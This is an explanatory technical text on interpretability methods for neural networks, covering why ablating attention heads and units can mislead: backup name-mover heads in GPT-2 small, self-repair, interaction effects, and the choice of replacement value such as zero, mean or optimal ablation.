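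Thresholds in later layers could explain the reversal. Suppose a unit adds 0.1 to the signals for 500 features, and later layers ignore any signal below 0.5. One of the features is present and has a total signal of 1. Masking the unit lowers this to 0.9 and has no other effect. Amplifying it 20 times adds 2 to every signal, so the model responds as if all 500 features were present. If a unit instead adds 0.3 to only two features, including the one that is present, masking it causes a larger loss, from 1 to 0.7, but amplifying it makes the model respond to only one absent feature.

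This explanation is a hypothesis. Another possibility is that backup components can make up for a missing contribution but can't cancel one that is far too large. In either case, an activation 20 times its usual value is probably off-distribution. The amplification experiment shows what the unit can do to the output at that activation, not what it does in the intact network.

A small loss from masking can also reflect redundancy. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) describes an extreme example in Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. Masking one, two or three of four critical units caused only mild damage, but masking all four raised perplexity by a factor of up to 100,000 to a million.

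### Testing more of what a unit responds to

The experiments on French, "social security" and news topics all compare a target with alternatives that the researchers chose. If a unit responds to ten concepts and the test set contains only one of them, removing the unit will reduce test performance only on that concept. The loss will therefore look selective, even though the unit also responds to nine others.

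Adding random text to the test set only partly solves this problem, because each missing concept may be rare. Suppose the unit also helps to predict a phrase that occurs once in every 100,000 tokens, and removing the unit raises the loss on that phrase by 5, which is a severe failure. The average loss rises by only 5 ÷ 100,000, or 0.00005. This is less than 0.002% of a typical loss of about 3, so a researcher would report that other text was unaffected. Averaging also hid the bed unit's effect on youth hostels.

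Rare concepts can also distort the evidence about what a unit responds to. Gurnee and colleagues found a unit that seemed to detect the titles of scientific papers, scoring above 0.95 out of 1 on a standard measure of accuracy. Yet less than half of its activations were on titles, and most of the rest were on section headings. Suppose, for example, that titles make up one token in 1,000 and that a unit fires on every title token and on 0.1% of other tokens. In a test with equal numbers of title and other tokens, the unit would look almost perfect. But in a million tokens of ordinary text, it would fire on 1,000 title tokens and 999 others.

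A better test would run the model on a large and varied collection of text, collect the tokens on which the unit is active, and group them by what they have in common. The sample should include moderate activations as well as the strongest ones, since a unit can respond strongly to one concept and moderately to several others. It should also include text where the supposed concept is unlikely to occur. For the French unit, Gurnee and colleagues recommend looking at the strongest activations in collections that should contain little French.

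The researcher would then remove the unit and measure the change in loss separately for each group of tokens, because an average over all tokens would hide damage to the small groups. Tokens that resemble the ones the unit seems to detect should have their own groups, such as section headings for a unit that seems to detect titles, or the other sense of a word for a unit that seems to detect one sense. If the changes in loss are small, removing the unit together with others that respond to the same tokens would show whether they compensate for one another.

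Even this test can't prove that a unit responds to only one concept, but it can put an upper limit on how often the unit responds to others. If researchers examine *n* randomly chosen activations and all of them are on French text, they can be 95% confident that other concepts account for less than 3 ÷ *n* of the unit's activations. With 300 activations, the limit is 1%. A unit that is active on a million tokens could still respond to something else on nearly 10,000 of them, and the model might depend on the unit for those tokens.

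## Attention heads with backups in the indirect object task

When removing a unit from a language model has little effect on its performance, other components may have compensated, but the experiments on French and German text could not show which ones. Researchers have identified some of the attention heads that compensate in one small task, which is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". The next word should be "John", the indirect object, because Mary is the one giving.

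Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out how GPT-2 small performs the indirect object task. The model has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of 12 layers. It gives every candidate for the next token a score, called a logit, and the answer margin is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Each additional point of margin multiplies the odds of the right name over the wrong one by about 2.7. Across 100,000 sentences, the margin averaged 3.56, and the right name scored higher 99.3% of the time.

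### How the model finds the name

A model can solve the task by listing the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found three main groups of heads that together do roughly this. Duplicate token heads act at the second "Mary" and signal that the name has occurred before. S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) carry this signal to the end of the sentence, where it makes the name mover heads attend less to "Mary". The name mover heads then attend to "John" and copy it to the output.

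The full circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. Two other groups help to detect the repeated name. The negative name movers lower the score of the right answer, perhaps because this limits the loss from confident mistakes. The last group, the backup name movers, takes over the copying when the researcher removes the main name movers.

Wang and colleagues identified the name movers by path patching rather than by simply removing heads. Path patching replaces a head's output with its output on a sentence containing other names, but only along the direct routes from that head to the final logits. The other heads still receive the original output, so they cannot respond to the change. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 supplied most of the margin (the first number is the layer and the second the head, both counted from 0). On average, they gave 59% of their attention to the right name. Wang and colleagues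 also simulated what each head would output if it attended fully to a single name. That name was among the top five tokens in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head.

Judged by ordinary ablation alone, the same three name movers would not stand out. When Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) set the outputs of all three to zero in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the margin fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, which means the right name went from being about 13 times as likely as the wrong one to about 10 times as likely. (Their sentences all follow one pattern, which may be why the starting margin is below 3.56.) They also searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and found some whose removal did similar damage.

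### Overdetermination and preemption

Suppose two components have activations *a* = 1 and *b* = 1, and the output is *y* = min(1, *a* + *b*). Removing either component alone leaves *y* at 1, but removing both reduces it to 0. Ablating one component at a time therefore shows no effect, even though the output depends entirely on the pair.

Philosophers have long discussed such cases, and *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applies one of their examples to neural networks. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. If both rocks hit at once and either alone would have broken the bottle, the breakage is overdetermined. If Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, it preempts Billy's, which would otherwise have broken it. In both versions, the bottle still breaks if only one of them throws.

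The formula min(1, *a* + *b*) describes overdetermination, because both components send their full signal in the intact network. For preemption, let the backup's output be *c* = (1 − *a*)*b* and the final output *y* = *a* + *c*. If *b* is 1, the backup outputs 0 while *a* is 1, then outputs 1 when *a* drops to 0.

| Intervention | Output under overdetermination | Output under preemption |
|---|---|---|
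| None | 1 | 1 |
| Remove the first component | 1 | 1 |
| Remove the second component | 1 | 1 |
| Remove both | 0 | 0 |
| Remove the first, hold the second's output at its intact value | 1 | 0 |

Single or joint ablations alone can't distinguish the two arrangements. The test in the last row can, because it holds the second component fixed so that it can't respond. This makes no difference under overdetermination, because the second component was already sending its signal. But if the component was inactive, as in preemption, holding it fixed removes the only replacement.

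Mueller says that ordinary ablation would find the main component in a case of preemption and miss only the backup. This is true if the backup compensates only partially. If it compensates fully, as in the table, ablation misses both. Mueller also suggests activating a component on an input where it is normally inactive. In either toy network, switching on either component while both are off raises the output from 0 to 1, so this experiment finds both.

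Preemption is better documented in language models than simultaneous overdetermination. Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components promote the same token, their contributions usually add up, so removing any one of them has at least a small measurable effect.

### How much damage later components offset

Backup heads are one source of self-repair, which is a change in later components that offsets part of the damage from an ablation within the same run of the model. To measure it, researchers compare two quantities. A component's direct effect is what its own output adds to the logit of the right token, with everything else held fixed. Its total effect is how much that logit changes when they replace the component's output and let the rest of the model respond. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations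 of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token, but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The same calculation works for the answer margin. Gong and colleagues reported that the three name movers directly contributed 2.52 points to the margin and that removing them lowered it by 0.28, so self-repair was 2.24 points, or 89% of their direct contribution.

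Self-repair also occurs in other tasks and larger models. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a model with 7 billion parameters as it completed 1,209 factual prompts, such as which sport a named player plays. They replaced each attention layer's output, one layer at a time, with its output on other prompts. Without self-repair, the total effect should be at least as large as the direct effect, since removing a layer can also disrupt later layers that use its output. The total effect was smaller on most prompts and in most layers. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, later components restored about 70% of the lost logit.

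Wang and colleagues suspected that models learn to compensate because of dropout during training. McGrath and colleagues ruled this out as a general explanation, since their model had trained without dropout. They conjecture instead that training may occasionally break a component by accident, which would favour networks that tolerate such failures.

Rushing and Nanda removed single heads instead of whole layers and used ordinary text instead of selected prompts. They found self-repair in many later heads, across several families of models. It was usually partial and varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. On some tokens, later components more than made up for the loss, so removing a helpful head raised the logit of the correct token. For some heads with substantial direct effects, the direct effect on a token hardly predicted the loss from ablation.

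The fraction of a head's contribution that later components restore depends on the head and the token, so no single correction to the measured loss can recover the original contribution. If the fraction were always 70%, a researcher could divide the measured loss by 0.3.

### Repair without a replacement

Some self-repair happens without any other component taking over the ablated one's function. McGrath and colleagues found that MLP blocks in later layers often lower the logit of the token that an attention layer has just promoted. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later block subtracts 0.7 in response. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3 and the measured self-repair is 0.7. In layer 23 of the 32-layer model, almost all the compensation was of this kind.

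Rushing and Nanda traced part of this reduced opposition to a few units in the last MLP block. The units that contributed most differed between prompts. No unit was among the ten strongest contributors on more than 16% of the tokens where one head in a small Pythia model was repaired most. A search for "the backup" of that head would therefore find different units on different text.

Normalisation also offsets damage. Before the model computes its logits, it divides the final residual stream by a scaling factor *S*, which is proportional to the length of the stream. A head's output usually points partly in the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream shorter. Dividing by a smaller factor, *S*′, then enlarges everything that remains. For a head with no later heads or blocks to respond to its loss, Rushing and Nanda derive

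change in the logit = (*S*/*S*′ − 1) × original logit + (*S*/*S*′) × change in direct effect

A small change in scale can have a large effect because the scale multiplies the entire logit. Suppose the logit of the right token is 15, the removed head contributed 0.5 of it, and *S*/*S*′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.30 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51, so the 2% change in scale offsets more than half the loss, and the logit falls by only 0.21.

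Rushing and Nanda estimate that, on the tokens where heads contributed most, normalisation offset an average of around 30% of a head's direct effect. They treat this as a rough indication because they had to limit the figure for each token to between 0% and 100% to keep extreme values from dominating. They at first assumed that self-repair was purposeful, but came to suspect that many cases are side effects of pushing a model into states that never occur in normal use.

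The backups in the indirect object task aren't a side effect of this kind. Gong and colleagues repeated their ablations with the scaling factors fixed at their values from the intact model, and the backup heads' effect still increased by about 80% as much as before.

### Removing the main heads and their backups together

Joint ablation shows how much the separate ablations had missed. Gong and colleagues ablated the three name movers, then the eight backups that Wang and colleagues had listed, then all eleven heads together, starting each time from a margin of 2.57.

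| Heads removed | Sum of the drops when removed one at a time | Drop when removed together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all eleven heads did almost twice as much damage as the sum of their separate effects, while for random sets of the same size the damage was roughly equal to the sum. Removing the eight backups does 0.30 points of damage when the name movers are present and 1.30 − 0.28 = 1.02 points when they are absent. Any statement about how much the backups matter must therefore specify which other heads are present.

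The eleven heads don't account for the whole ability either. Without them, the margin was still 1.27, and the model chose the right name in 71% of sentences.

Gong and colleagues also measured how much each group of heads wrote directly towards the right name before and after they removed the name movers. The backups' contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The combined contribution of the other 133 heads rose slightly more, from −0.77 to +0.39, so the listed backups supplied only about half of the compensation. Much of the other heads' rise probably came from the two negative name movers among them, which normally lower the right name's score and did so less after the removal.

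Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held the backups at their intact outputs, as in the last row of the table for the two toy networks, to test whether the repair depends on the backups changing their output. The margin fell by a further 0.57 points. Holding the backups fixed would have made no difference if they had already been sending their full signal, so at least part of this repair is preemption. But the backups were contributing something before the ablation, so real backups are less silent than the toy one.

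Redundancy hides even more in small transformers trained to sort lists of numbers. In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) trained models with 20 heads and blocks on this task, then looked for components that a gradient-based measure rated highly but that did little damage when removed alone. Removing one of them lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, and removing a model's whole group lowered it by 43.8. Ye describes this as 14 times what the individual results predict, but that ratio compares the joint loss with the average loss for one component. The groups averaged at least 3.5 components, so the individual losses would sum to about 11 points or more, and the ratio would be roughly four at most. Ye also chose these components partly because removing them individually did little damage, so the selection itself lowers the 3.1-point average.

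### Searching for backups

Finding redundant heads by trial and error quickly becomes impractical. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 sets of three, and larger models have many more. Gong and colleagues reduce the search by starting from a set of main heads that the researcher already knows. For every other head they measure the effect of removing it twice, once with the main heads in place and once without them, and compute

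score = size of the effect without the main heads − size of the effect with them

The size of an effect is the change in the model's logits for all possible next tokens, with changes to likely tokens weighted more heavily. A head scores about zero if it has no effect in either condition or the same effect in both. A backup scores highly because its effect grows once the main heads are removed. With three main heads and 141 candidates, the procedure takes 283 evaluations beyond the initial run of the intact model.

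Gong and colleagues checked the ranking by computing the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. Chance would give 0.5. The probability was 0.94 for their score, 0.60 for ordinary single ablation, and 0.76 when they used only the measurement taken without the main heads. The ranking worked about as well with other replacement values. When they instead removed three other heads that matched the name movers in depth and damage, the probability fell to about 0.40, so the score does not simply pick out heads that matter more in any damaged model.

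A probability of 0.94 still leaves many errors at the top of the list, because other heads outnumber backups 133 to 8. The top eight heads included four of the listed backups, and the top 20 included six. Some unlisted heads may be backups that Wang and colleagues missed. Holding the top eight fixed after removing the name movers caused a loss of 0.90 points, more than holding the eight listed backups fixed. But holding fixed eight heads that tend to be active at the same time as the name movers caused a loss of 1.97 points, and only three of those were listed backups. A large loss in this test is therefore not enough to identify a backup.

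Gong and colleagues also prove that a perfectly silent backup can look identical to an irrelevant head in the intact model if the researcher measures only each head's activation, its gradient and the effect of removing it alone. The actual backups, however, give 19% of their attention to the right name in the intact model, compared with 3% for other heads. Ranking heads by this attention alone finds the backups with a probability of 0.96, but a researcher can use this measure only after learning that the main heads work by attending to the name.

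It is less certain how well the method works elsewhere. In eleven of twelve tests on four groups of heads in GPT-2 small, the score agreed with repair measured by holding heads fixed, but the rank correlation averaged only 0.12 across all twelve. The method also needs the main heads as a starting point, and ordinary ablation may have missed those too.

### What a single head's effect includes

The effect of removing one head depends on the state of the other heads even when the researcher removes nothing else. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, separate the two influences. Take a clean sentence and a corrupted one with the same structure but three unrelated names, and let *M* be the component under study. Four runs of the model give four answer margins:

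- *Y*₁: the clean sentence
- *Y*₂: the clean sentence, with the output of *M* taken from the corrupted one
- *Y*₃: the corrupted sentence, with the output of *M* taken from the clean one
- *Y*₄: the corrupted sentence

The usual measure of a component's importance is *Y*₁ − *Y*₂, the damage from replacing *M* while everything else processes the clean sentence. The pure effect is *Y*₃ − *Y*₄, the benefit of restoring *M* while everything else processes the corrupted one. They differ by the interaction effect:

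measured effect = pure effect + interaction effect

interaction effect = *Y*₁ − *Y*₂ − *Y*₃ + *Y*₄

For the first component in min(1, *a* + *b*), with corrupted values of 0, the pure effect is 1 − 0 = 1 and the interaction effect is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, so the measured effect is 0. The two effects also nearly cancel for name mover 9.9 in GPT-2 small. Its pure effect of 2.575 is the largest of all 144 heads, but its interaction effect is −2.281, which leaves a measured effect of 0.294, the twelfth largest.

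The pure effect also fails as a measure for some heads. Duplicate token heads have pure effects near zero but clear measured effects. Restoring one of them in the corrupted sentence has little effect because the heads that would use its signal are still processing a sentence without a repeated name. Choosing heads by pure effect would therefore leave out most of those that detect the repetition.

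The interaction effect is zero if the change of sentence doesn't alter the output of *M*, if it doesn't alter anything that reaches later layers by a route around *M*, or if later layers simply add the two contributions together. More generally, Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

|interaction effect| ≤ change in *M* × change in the rest × curvature of the later layers

Curvature here means how far the later layers' response is from linear. The function min(1, *a* + *b*) stays flat once the sum reaches 1, so its two inputs interact even though it first adds them.

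Researchers can shrink the interaction by using a corrupted sentence close to the clean one. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues swapped the two names, ranking the heads by measured effect and by pure effect gave nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.92. When the corrupted sentence had three unrelated names, the correlation was 0.51. But swapping the names also hides some of the circuit, because both sentences still contain a repeated name. All four induction heads, which help to detect the repetition, drop out of the top 26.

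A large group of heads can even switch from helping to hurting when another large group is removed. Removing the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the margin by 4.75, but removing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads add 1.44 points to the margin when the circuit is intact but subtract 1.08 when it is gone. A researcher who tested those 118 heads in only one of the two conditions would call them helpful or harmful depending on which condition they chose.

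### What changing one head at a time can detect

Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, asked which interactions an experiment could reveal in principle if it only ever replaces one head's output at a time. Suppose head A feeds head B, and summarise their outputs by the numbers *a* and *b*. Replacing A's output lets B respond, so *b* follows *a* along some line, *b* = *ma* + *k*. Replacing B's output leaves A at its clean value, *a*₀. The experiment therefore only visits two lines in the plane of possible values. Now take any theory of how the output depends on *a* and *b*, and add a multiple of

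(*a* − *a*₀)(*b* − *ma* − *k*)

This term is zero on both lines, so the new theory fits all the single-head data exactly as well as the old one. The two theories can still predict very different results when both heads change.

The undetectable share of a theory grows with the number of heads. A polynomial of degree three or less in two variables, one per head, has 10 coefficients. Data along two lines can fix only 7 combinations of them, which leaves 30% undetermined. With five heads, the data fix 16 of 56, leaving 71% undetermined. These results assume that B responds to A exactly along a straight line. In three trained models, the responses were scattered around a line, so single-head experiments could detect the interaction weakly. In 171 of 185 runs, however, the interaction was more than ten times as visible, in mean square, when Kadu and colleagues changed both sites together.

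They then measured an interaction directly by running the missing combinations. Writing *Y*(A) for the answer margin when only A's output changes and B's is held at its clean value, and so on, they computed

contrast = *Y*(A and B) − *Y*(A) − *Y*(B) + *Y*(neither)

The contrast is zero if B's effect is the same whether or not A has changed. With S-inhibition heads as A and name movers as B, the median contrast across runs was 2.62% of what a name mover usually contributes, although the largest single deviation in a typical run was 17.4%. The interaction was also small in all eight sentence patterns of a preregistered repeat on 24 new sentences. Kadu and colleagues still call the result exploratory because the contrast for most pairs of control heads was too close to numerical noise for comparison.

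S-inhibition heads influence name movers mainly by changing where the name movers attend, and so what they output. The experiment excluded that influence by design because it forced the name mover's output to chosen values. The result therefore doesn't mean that the two kinds of head work independently.

It would miss a backup for the same reason. In the toy case of preemption, *y* = *a* + *c* adds the two outputs, so the contrast is zero even though the backup replaces the main component completely. For min(1, *a* + *b*), removing the two components gives a contrast of 0 − 1 − 1 + 1 = −1. Detecting a takeover requires letting the backup respond, as in the joint ablations of Gong and colleagues. Holding the backup's output fixed detects a different kind of redundancy, in which both signals are already present and the later layers need only one.

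### Reading no loss as no role

The first error that backups can cause is concluding that a component does nothing because removing it causes only a small loss. The name movers attend to the right name, copy what they attend to, and directly supply most of the margin, yet removing all three lowers the margin by only 0.28 points out of 2.57. Claim 3, that the component plays this role in the intact network, is well supported here, even though the ablation only weakly supports claim 1, that performance depends on the component. The four claims rise in strength only for a researcher who relies on ablation, because other evidence can support the third when the first looks doubtful.

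Single ablations are even more misleading for the MLP blocks in the same model. Wang and colleagues found that the model still did the task well when they removed any one block after the first, but could not do it at all when they removed all of those blocks. As with image units that share a class, knowing that a model can do without each component tells us little about whether it can do without all of them.

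Backups can also make a loss look selective when the removed head serves more than one task. If a head contributes equally to tasks A and B, but later heads can take over for it only on A, removing it harms only B, and a researcher would report a single dissociation. A second head with the opposite pattern of backups would complete a double dissociation that passes Davies's test. The dissociation would reflect where the model has spare capacity, even though both heads serve both tasks. Measuring each head's direct effect on both tasks, or removing the heads along with their backups, would reveal this.

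### Reading a backup's conditional role as its ordinary one

Conversely, a head that matters once the name movers are gone may not do the same job when they are present. Vaidyanathan and colleagues report that backup head 11.2 lowers the margin by 0.36 points in the intact model but raises it by 0.24 points after the name movers are removed. Calling it a name mover based on the second figure would get even the direction of its ordinary effect wrong.

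The label "backup" also covers heads that behave differently. Wang and colleagues chose the eight because each had a direct effect above a 2% threshold after they removed the name movers, and found that only four of them behave much like name movers. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested whether the effects of those four grow when the name movers are missing. The effects of three, 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10, hardly changed. Head 9.0 could not have responded, because it reads the residual stream before any name mover writes to it. These three look more like minor name movers that were contributing all along. Head 10.2 fits the label much better, because its effect rises from 0.05 to 0.31.

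A head that contributes little on these sentences may still be regularly active on other text. Rushing and Nanda found that on general text some of the backup heads copy names while the main name movers are intact. When they gave the backups the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backups began copying names in this task too. They speculate that both groups respond to the same signal that a name is needed, and that the earlier heads usually meet that need before the later ones act. They note that some other heads, such as induction heads, don't seem to have such backups.

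If the account is right, these heads copy names more generally, and "backup" describes what they do on one family of sentences. A researcher could test this by removing a backup head on ordinary text where it already copies a name, while leaving the name movers in place. If performance dropped, that would be evidence about the head's role in the intact network, which the loss after removing the name movers cannot provide.

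## Attention heads in GPT-2 small under different replacement values and controls

Researchers still have no better test of whether a model uses a head than removing it, even though backup heads can make an important head look unimportant. If performance falls when nothing else has changed, the head's output was making a difference. Looking at which tokens a head attends to provides weaker evidence, because an attention pattern can accompany a computation without contributing to it. Kadem and Zheng recount how this approach lost favour after 2019, when Jain and Wallace found that very different attention patterns could produce the same predictions, and Serrano and Smith found that removing the most attended tokens often changed little. Kadem and Zheng therefore call head ablation the strongest available method for checking an explanation of what a model does.

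*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that zeroing five heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered performance on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by 40.6% and on arithmetic by 60.2%, but general ability by only 1.0%. Zeroing five random heads lowered performance by about 6% or less on each of eight tests. When the five chosen heads output their average values instead of zero, the losses were similar, at 36.3%, 55.4% and 1.0%.

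The agreement between the results for zero and the average is important because later layers still receive a value from an ablated head, even if that value is zero. Researchers who use ablation to infer what a head does assume that performance falls because they removed the head's normal output, but it can also fall because of the value they replaced it with.

### Five replacement values

Let *h*(*x*) be a head's output on the current input *x*. Researchers commonly replace it with one of five values:

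- zero ablation uses 0
- mean ablation uses the average of *h* over many inputs
- resample ablation uses *h*(*x*′), where *x*′ is another input chosen at random
- counterfactual ablation uses *h*(*x**), where *x** is a copy of *x* edited to remove the information under study
- optimal ablation uses the constant that does the least damage on average, as Li and Janson (2024) proposed in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*.

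Heads add their outputs to the residual stream, so zeroing a head is the same as deleting it, and mean-ablating it is the same as replacing it with a fixed bias. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) use both facts in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* to cut GPT-2 small down to the parts needed for one task.

All of these methods except counterfactual ablation ignore the current input, so their replacement values contain no information about it. Counterfactual ablation keeps some of that information. For the indirect object task, researchers change the names in a sentence and keep the other words, which gives the head a plausible output for a sentence of that form. The method needs a new edit for every task, and Li and Janson note that a suitable edit may not exist for more general behaviour.

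Averages can also accidentally contain information about the input. Li and Janson average a head's output separately at each token position, and their prompts vary in length. If only one prompt reaches a certain position, the average there is that prompt's own value. They avoid this by pooling the later positions.

The choice of replacement value can decide the result, as with the imagined unit whose activation is always near 5. Suppose an activation stays near 10 and varies by only 0.1, and a later unit switches on whenever that activation exceeds 5. Setting the activation to zero switches the later unit off for every input, although this removes little information. Replacing the activation with its average, or with its value on another input, would leave the later unit on. A researcher who used zero would conclude that the activation is vital, while one who used the average would conclude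 that it does nothing.

Both conclusions are defensible. The model needs something to keep the later unit on, just as LLaMA2-7B needs its massive activations, but people who say a component performs a task usually mean more than that.

The result of mean ablation also depends on which inputs the researcher averages over. Suppose the activation is near 10 on indirect object sentences but near 0 on other text, because it signals that a name should come next. Averaging over indirect object sentences gives a value near 10, so mean ablation preserves the signal and has little or no effect. Averaging over ordinary text gives a value near 0, which removes the signal. Researchers who report a small effect under mean ablation therefore need to state which inputs they averaged over.

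### Deleting information and inserting false information

Li and Janson ask how well the model could have done on a task without the component. They distinguish two ways a replacement value can lower performance: deletion, where later layers lose information they would have used, and spoofing, where the replacement gives those layers false information. After spoofing, the model may treat the input as a different one, or it may receive contradictory signals and respond in a way it never did in training.

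Suppose a model labels two equally common inputs, relies on a single head to tell them apart, and gives the correct label a probability of 99%. If it lost the head's information and responded sensibly, it would give each label 50%. Li and Janson measure damage by the KL divergence between the intact and ablated predictions, which would be 0.64 in this case. Resample ablation instead supplies the head's output for the other input half the time, so the model gives 99% to the wrong label and the divergence is 4.50. The rest of the time, the replacement equals the original and does no damage. The average is 2.25, about three and a half times the damage from losing the information. In Li and Janson's own version of this example, the model is completely certain, so inserting the wrong value makes the damage infinite.

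Both of the head's outputs in this example are values the model often produces, so avoiding off-distribution activations does not prevent spoofing. Li and Janson also argue that almost every ablation is off-distribution. The other units in a layer usually determine a unit's activation almost exactly, so changing one unit creates a combination that ordinary inputs never produce. Many such combinations are harmless because later layers treat the new value like the old one.

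Optimal ablation replaces a head's output with the constant that does the least damage, and is meant to isolate the effect of deleting information. Zero and average ablation also use constants, so neither can do less damage. Resample ablation picks a value at random, independently of the current input, so its expected damage is an average over constants and can't be lower either. All four methods remove all of the head's information about the input. If zeroing a head does more damage than the best constant, the extra damage can't come from the missing information, and Li and Janson attribute it to spoofing.

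The average would be the best constant if later layers responded in proportion to the activation and the researcher measured damage by squared error. Real networks have thresholds, so Li and Janson start from the average and adjust it by gradient descent to reduce the damage. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses the same procedure and stops the search when the loss on separate validation prompts no longer improves. This guards against a constant that suits only the prompts used to find it.

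### How much of the measured damage is spoofing

Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small's 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks, removing one component at a time on the indirect object task. For the median component, the table gives the optimal effect as a share of each method's effect. It also gives each method's average effect and the rank correlation of its results with those of counterfactual ablation.

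| Replacement | Optimal effect as a share of this effect | Average effect | Correlation with counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.0584 | 0.590 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.0559 | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.0405 | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 0.0296 | 1 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.0035 | 0.907 |

On Li and Janson's account, spoofing causes about 89% of the damage from zero ablation of the median component, compared with 82% for resample ablation and 67% for mean ablation. These experiments therefore mostly measure the model's reaction to the replacement value.

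The effects also appear to be too large by different factors, which matters because it can change the ranking of heads. The ranking from zero ablation agrees only moderately with the one from counterfactual ablation, which Li and Janson regard as the best of the earlier methods when a good edit exists. The ranking from optimal ablation is much closer to the counterfactual one.

Counterfactual ablation is still an imperfect standard. Its average effect is more than eight times that of optimal ablation, but the two effects are close for the median component, so a few components must have counterfactual effects far above their optimal ones. Heads that copy names are likely candidates. If such a head's output is replaced with its output from a sentence with other names, the replacement promotes a name absent from the current sentence, which is worse than promoting no name.

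The replacement value also changes how good the hand-made circuit for this task looks. Li and Janson searched automatically for sets of connections that could do the task with the inputs along all other connections replaced. Under mean, resample and counterfactual ablation, the search found circuits that had fewer connections than the hand-made one and did 84% to 85% less damage. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size did only 29% less damage. Li and Janson count this smaller gap in favour of optimal ablation, because the people who built the hand-made circuit studied the model closely and probably included the important parts. Their argument is reasonable, but it depends on the hand-made circuit being nearly right.

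### What the least damaging constant leaves unsolved

Some components may have no neutral replacement value. If a head always sends a strong, exact signal about the input, every constant it could output may indicate some particular input. Even the best constant then inserts false information, and Li and Janson accept that optimal ablation reduces spoofing without eliminating it.

The search for a constant favours any value that restores performance, so it may also find one that triggers a mechanism the intact model doesn't use for the task. Li and Janson think this is unlikely for complex tasks because dormant mechanisms would waste the model's capacity. The backup name movers are a reason to doubt this, since they are spare heads in GPT-2 small for the task Li and Janson studied. Some networks also have pathways that are inactive on ordinary inputs but can be activated by an intervention.

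Optimal ablation also does not stop later components from compensating for the ablated head. A head with a small effect under optimal ablation may have no information that the model needs, or it may have a backup. Optimal ablation removes the spoofing that can exaggerate a head's importance under zero ablation, but it leaves the self-repair, so it can understate that importance.

Training can also produce a neutral value. If it randomly sets components to zero, as dropout does, later layers learn to treat zero as no information from that component. Zero ablation then measures the effect of deletion fairly well. But Li and Janson point out that such training also encourages the network to spread each function over many components, leaving less specialisation for ablation to find. The version of AlexNet retrained with dropout is an example.

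### Image units for which zero is the safer value

Morcos and colleagues found the opposite in image classifiers. They removed more and more units from convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, setting each to zero or to its average, computed separately for every position in the image. Setting units to their averages did significantly more damage than setting them to zero.

The likely reason is that these units can't have negative activations and many have zero activation on most images. Suppose a unit's activation is 0 on 80% of images and 10 on the other 20%, averaging 2. If a later unit turns on when this activation exceeds 1, mean ablation turns it on for every image, which is wrong for 80% of them. Replacing the activation with 0 is wrong for only 20%, and no constant is wrong less often. The mean is even less suitable when many units are removed, because the network then receives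 a weak signal for every feature at once, which no real image would produce.

Attention heads have no such resting state. Their outputs can be positive or negative, and an output of exactly zero would be unusual. Which of the two values is better therefore depends on how the component's activations are distributed and how later layers respond to them. Zero was a sensible choice for Morcos and colleagues' networks, and their finding about selective units doesn't appear to result from an unusually harmful replacement.

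### Zeroing the wrong numbers

A researcher can also choose a suitable replacement value but insert it in the wrong place. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) describes such a mistake in an existing program for ablating heads in GPT-2 small.

Each layer of GPT-2 small has 12 heads, and each head produces 64 numbers. The model joins these into a list of 768, multiplies the list by a matrix, and adds the resulting 768 numbers to the residual stream. Each of the resulting numbers can contain contributions from all 12 heads. The program zeroed a block of 64 numbers after the multiplication, when it should have zeroed the head's own 64 numbers before it.

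Suppose two heads output *p* and *q*, and the matrix turns them into *p* + *q* and *p* − *q*. Removing the second head sets *q* to zero, which gives *p* and *p*. Zeroing the second number after the multiplication instead gives *p* + *q* and 0, which keeps some of the second head's output and loses part of the first head's contribution.

Huang compared the two versions on a copying task. The model reads four random words and a full stop, then the first three words again, and has to predict the fourth. Huang zeroed each of the 144 heads in turn and measured how far the log-probability of the right word fell. The effects from the misplaced version correlated at only 0.057 with those from the correct one, and the two versions had none of their five most important heads in common. In DistilGPT2, a smaller related model with 72 heads, the correlation was 0.001, and the top five again had no overlap.

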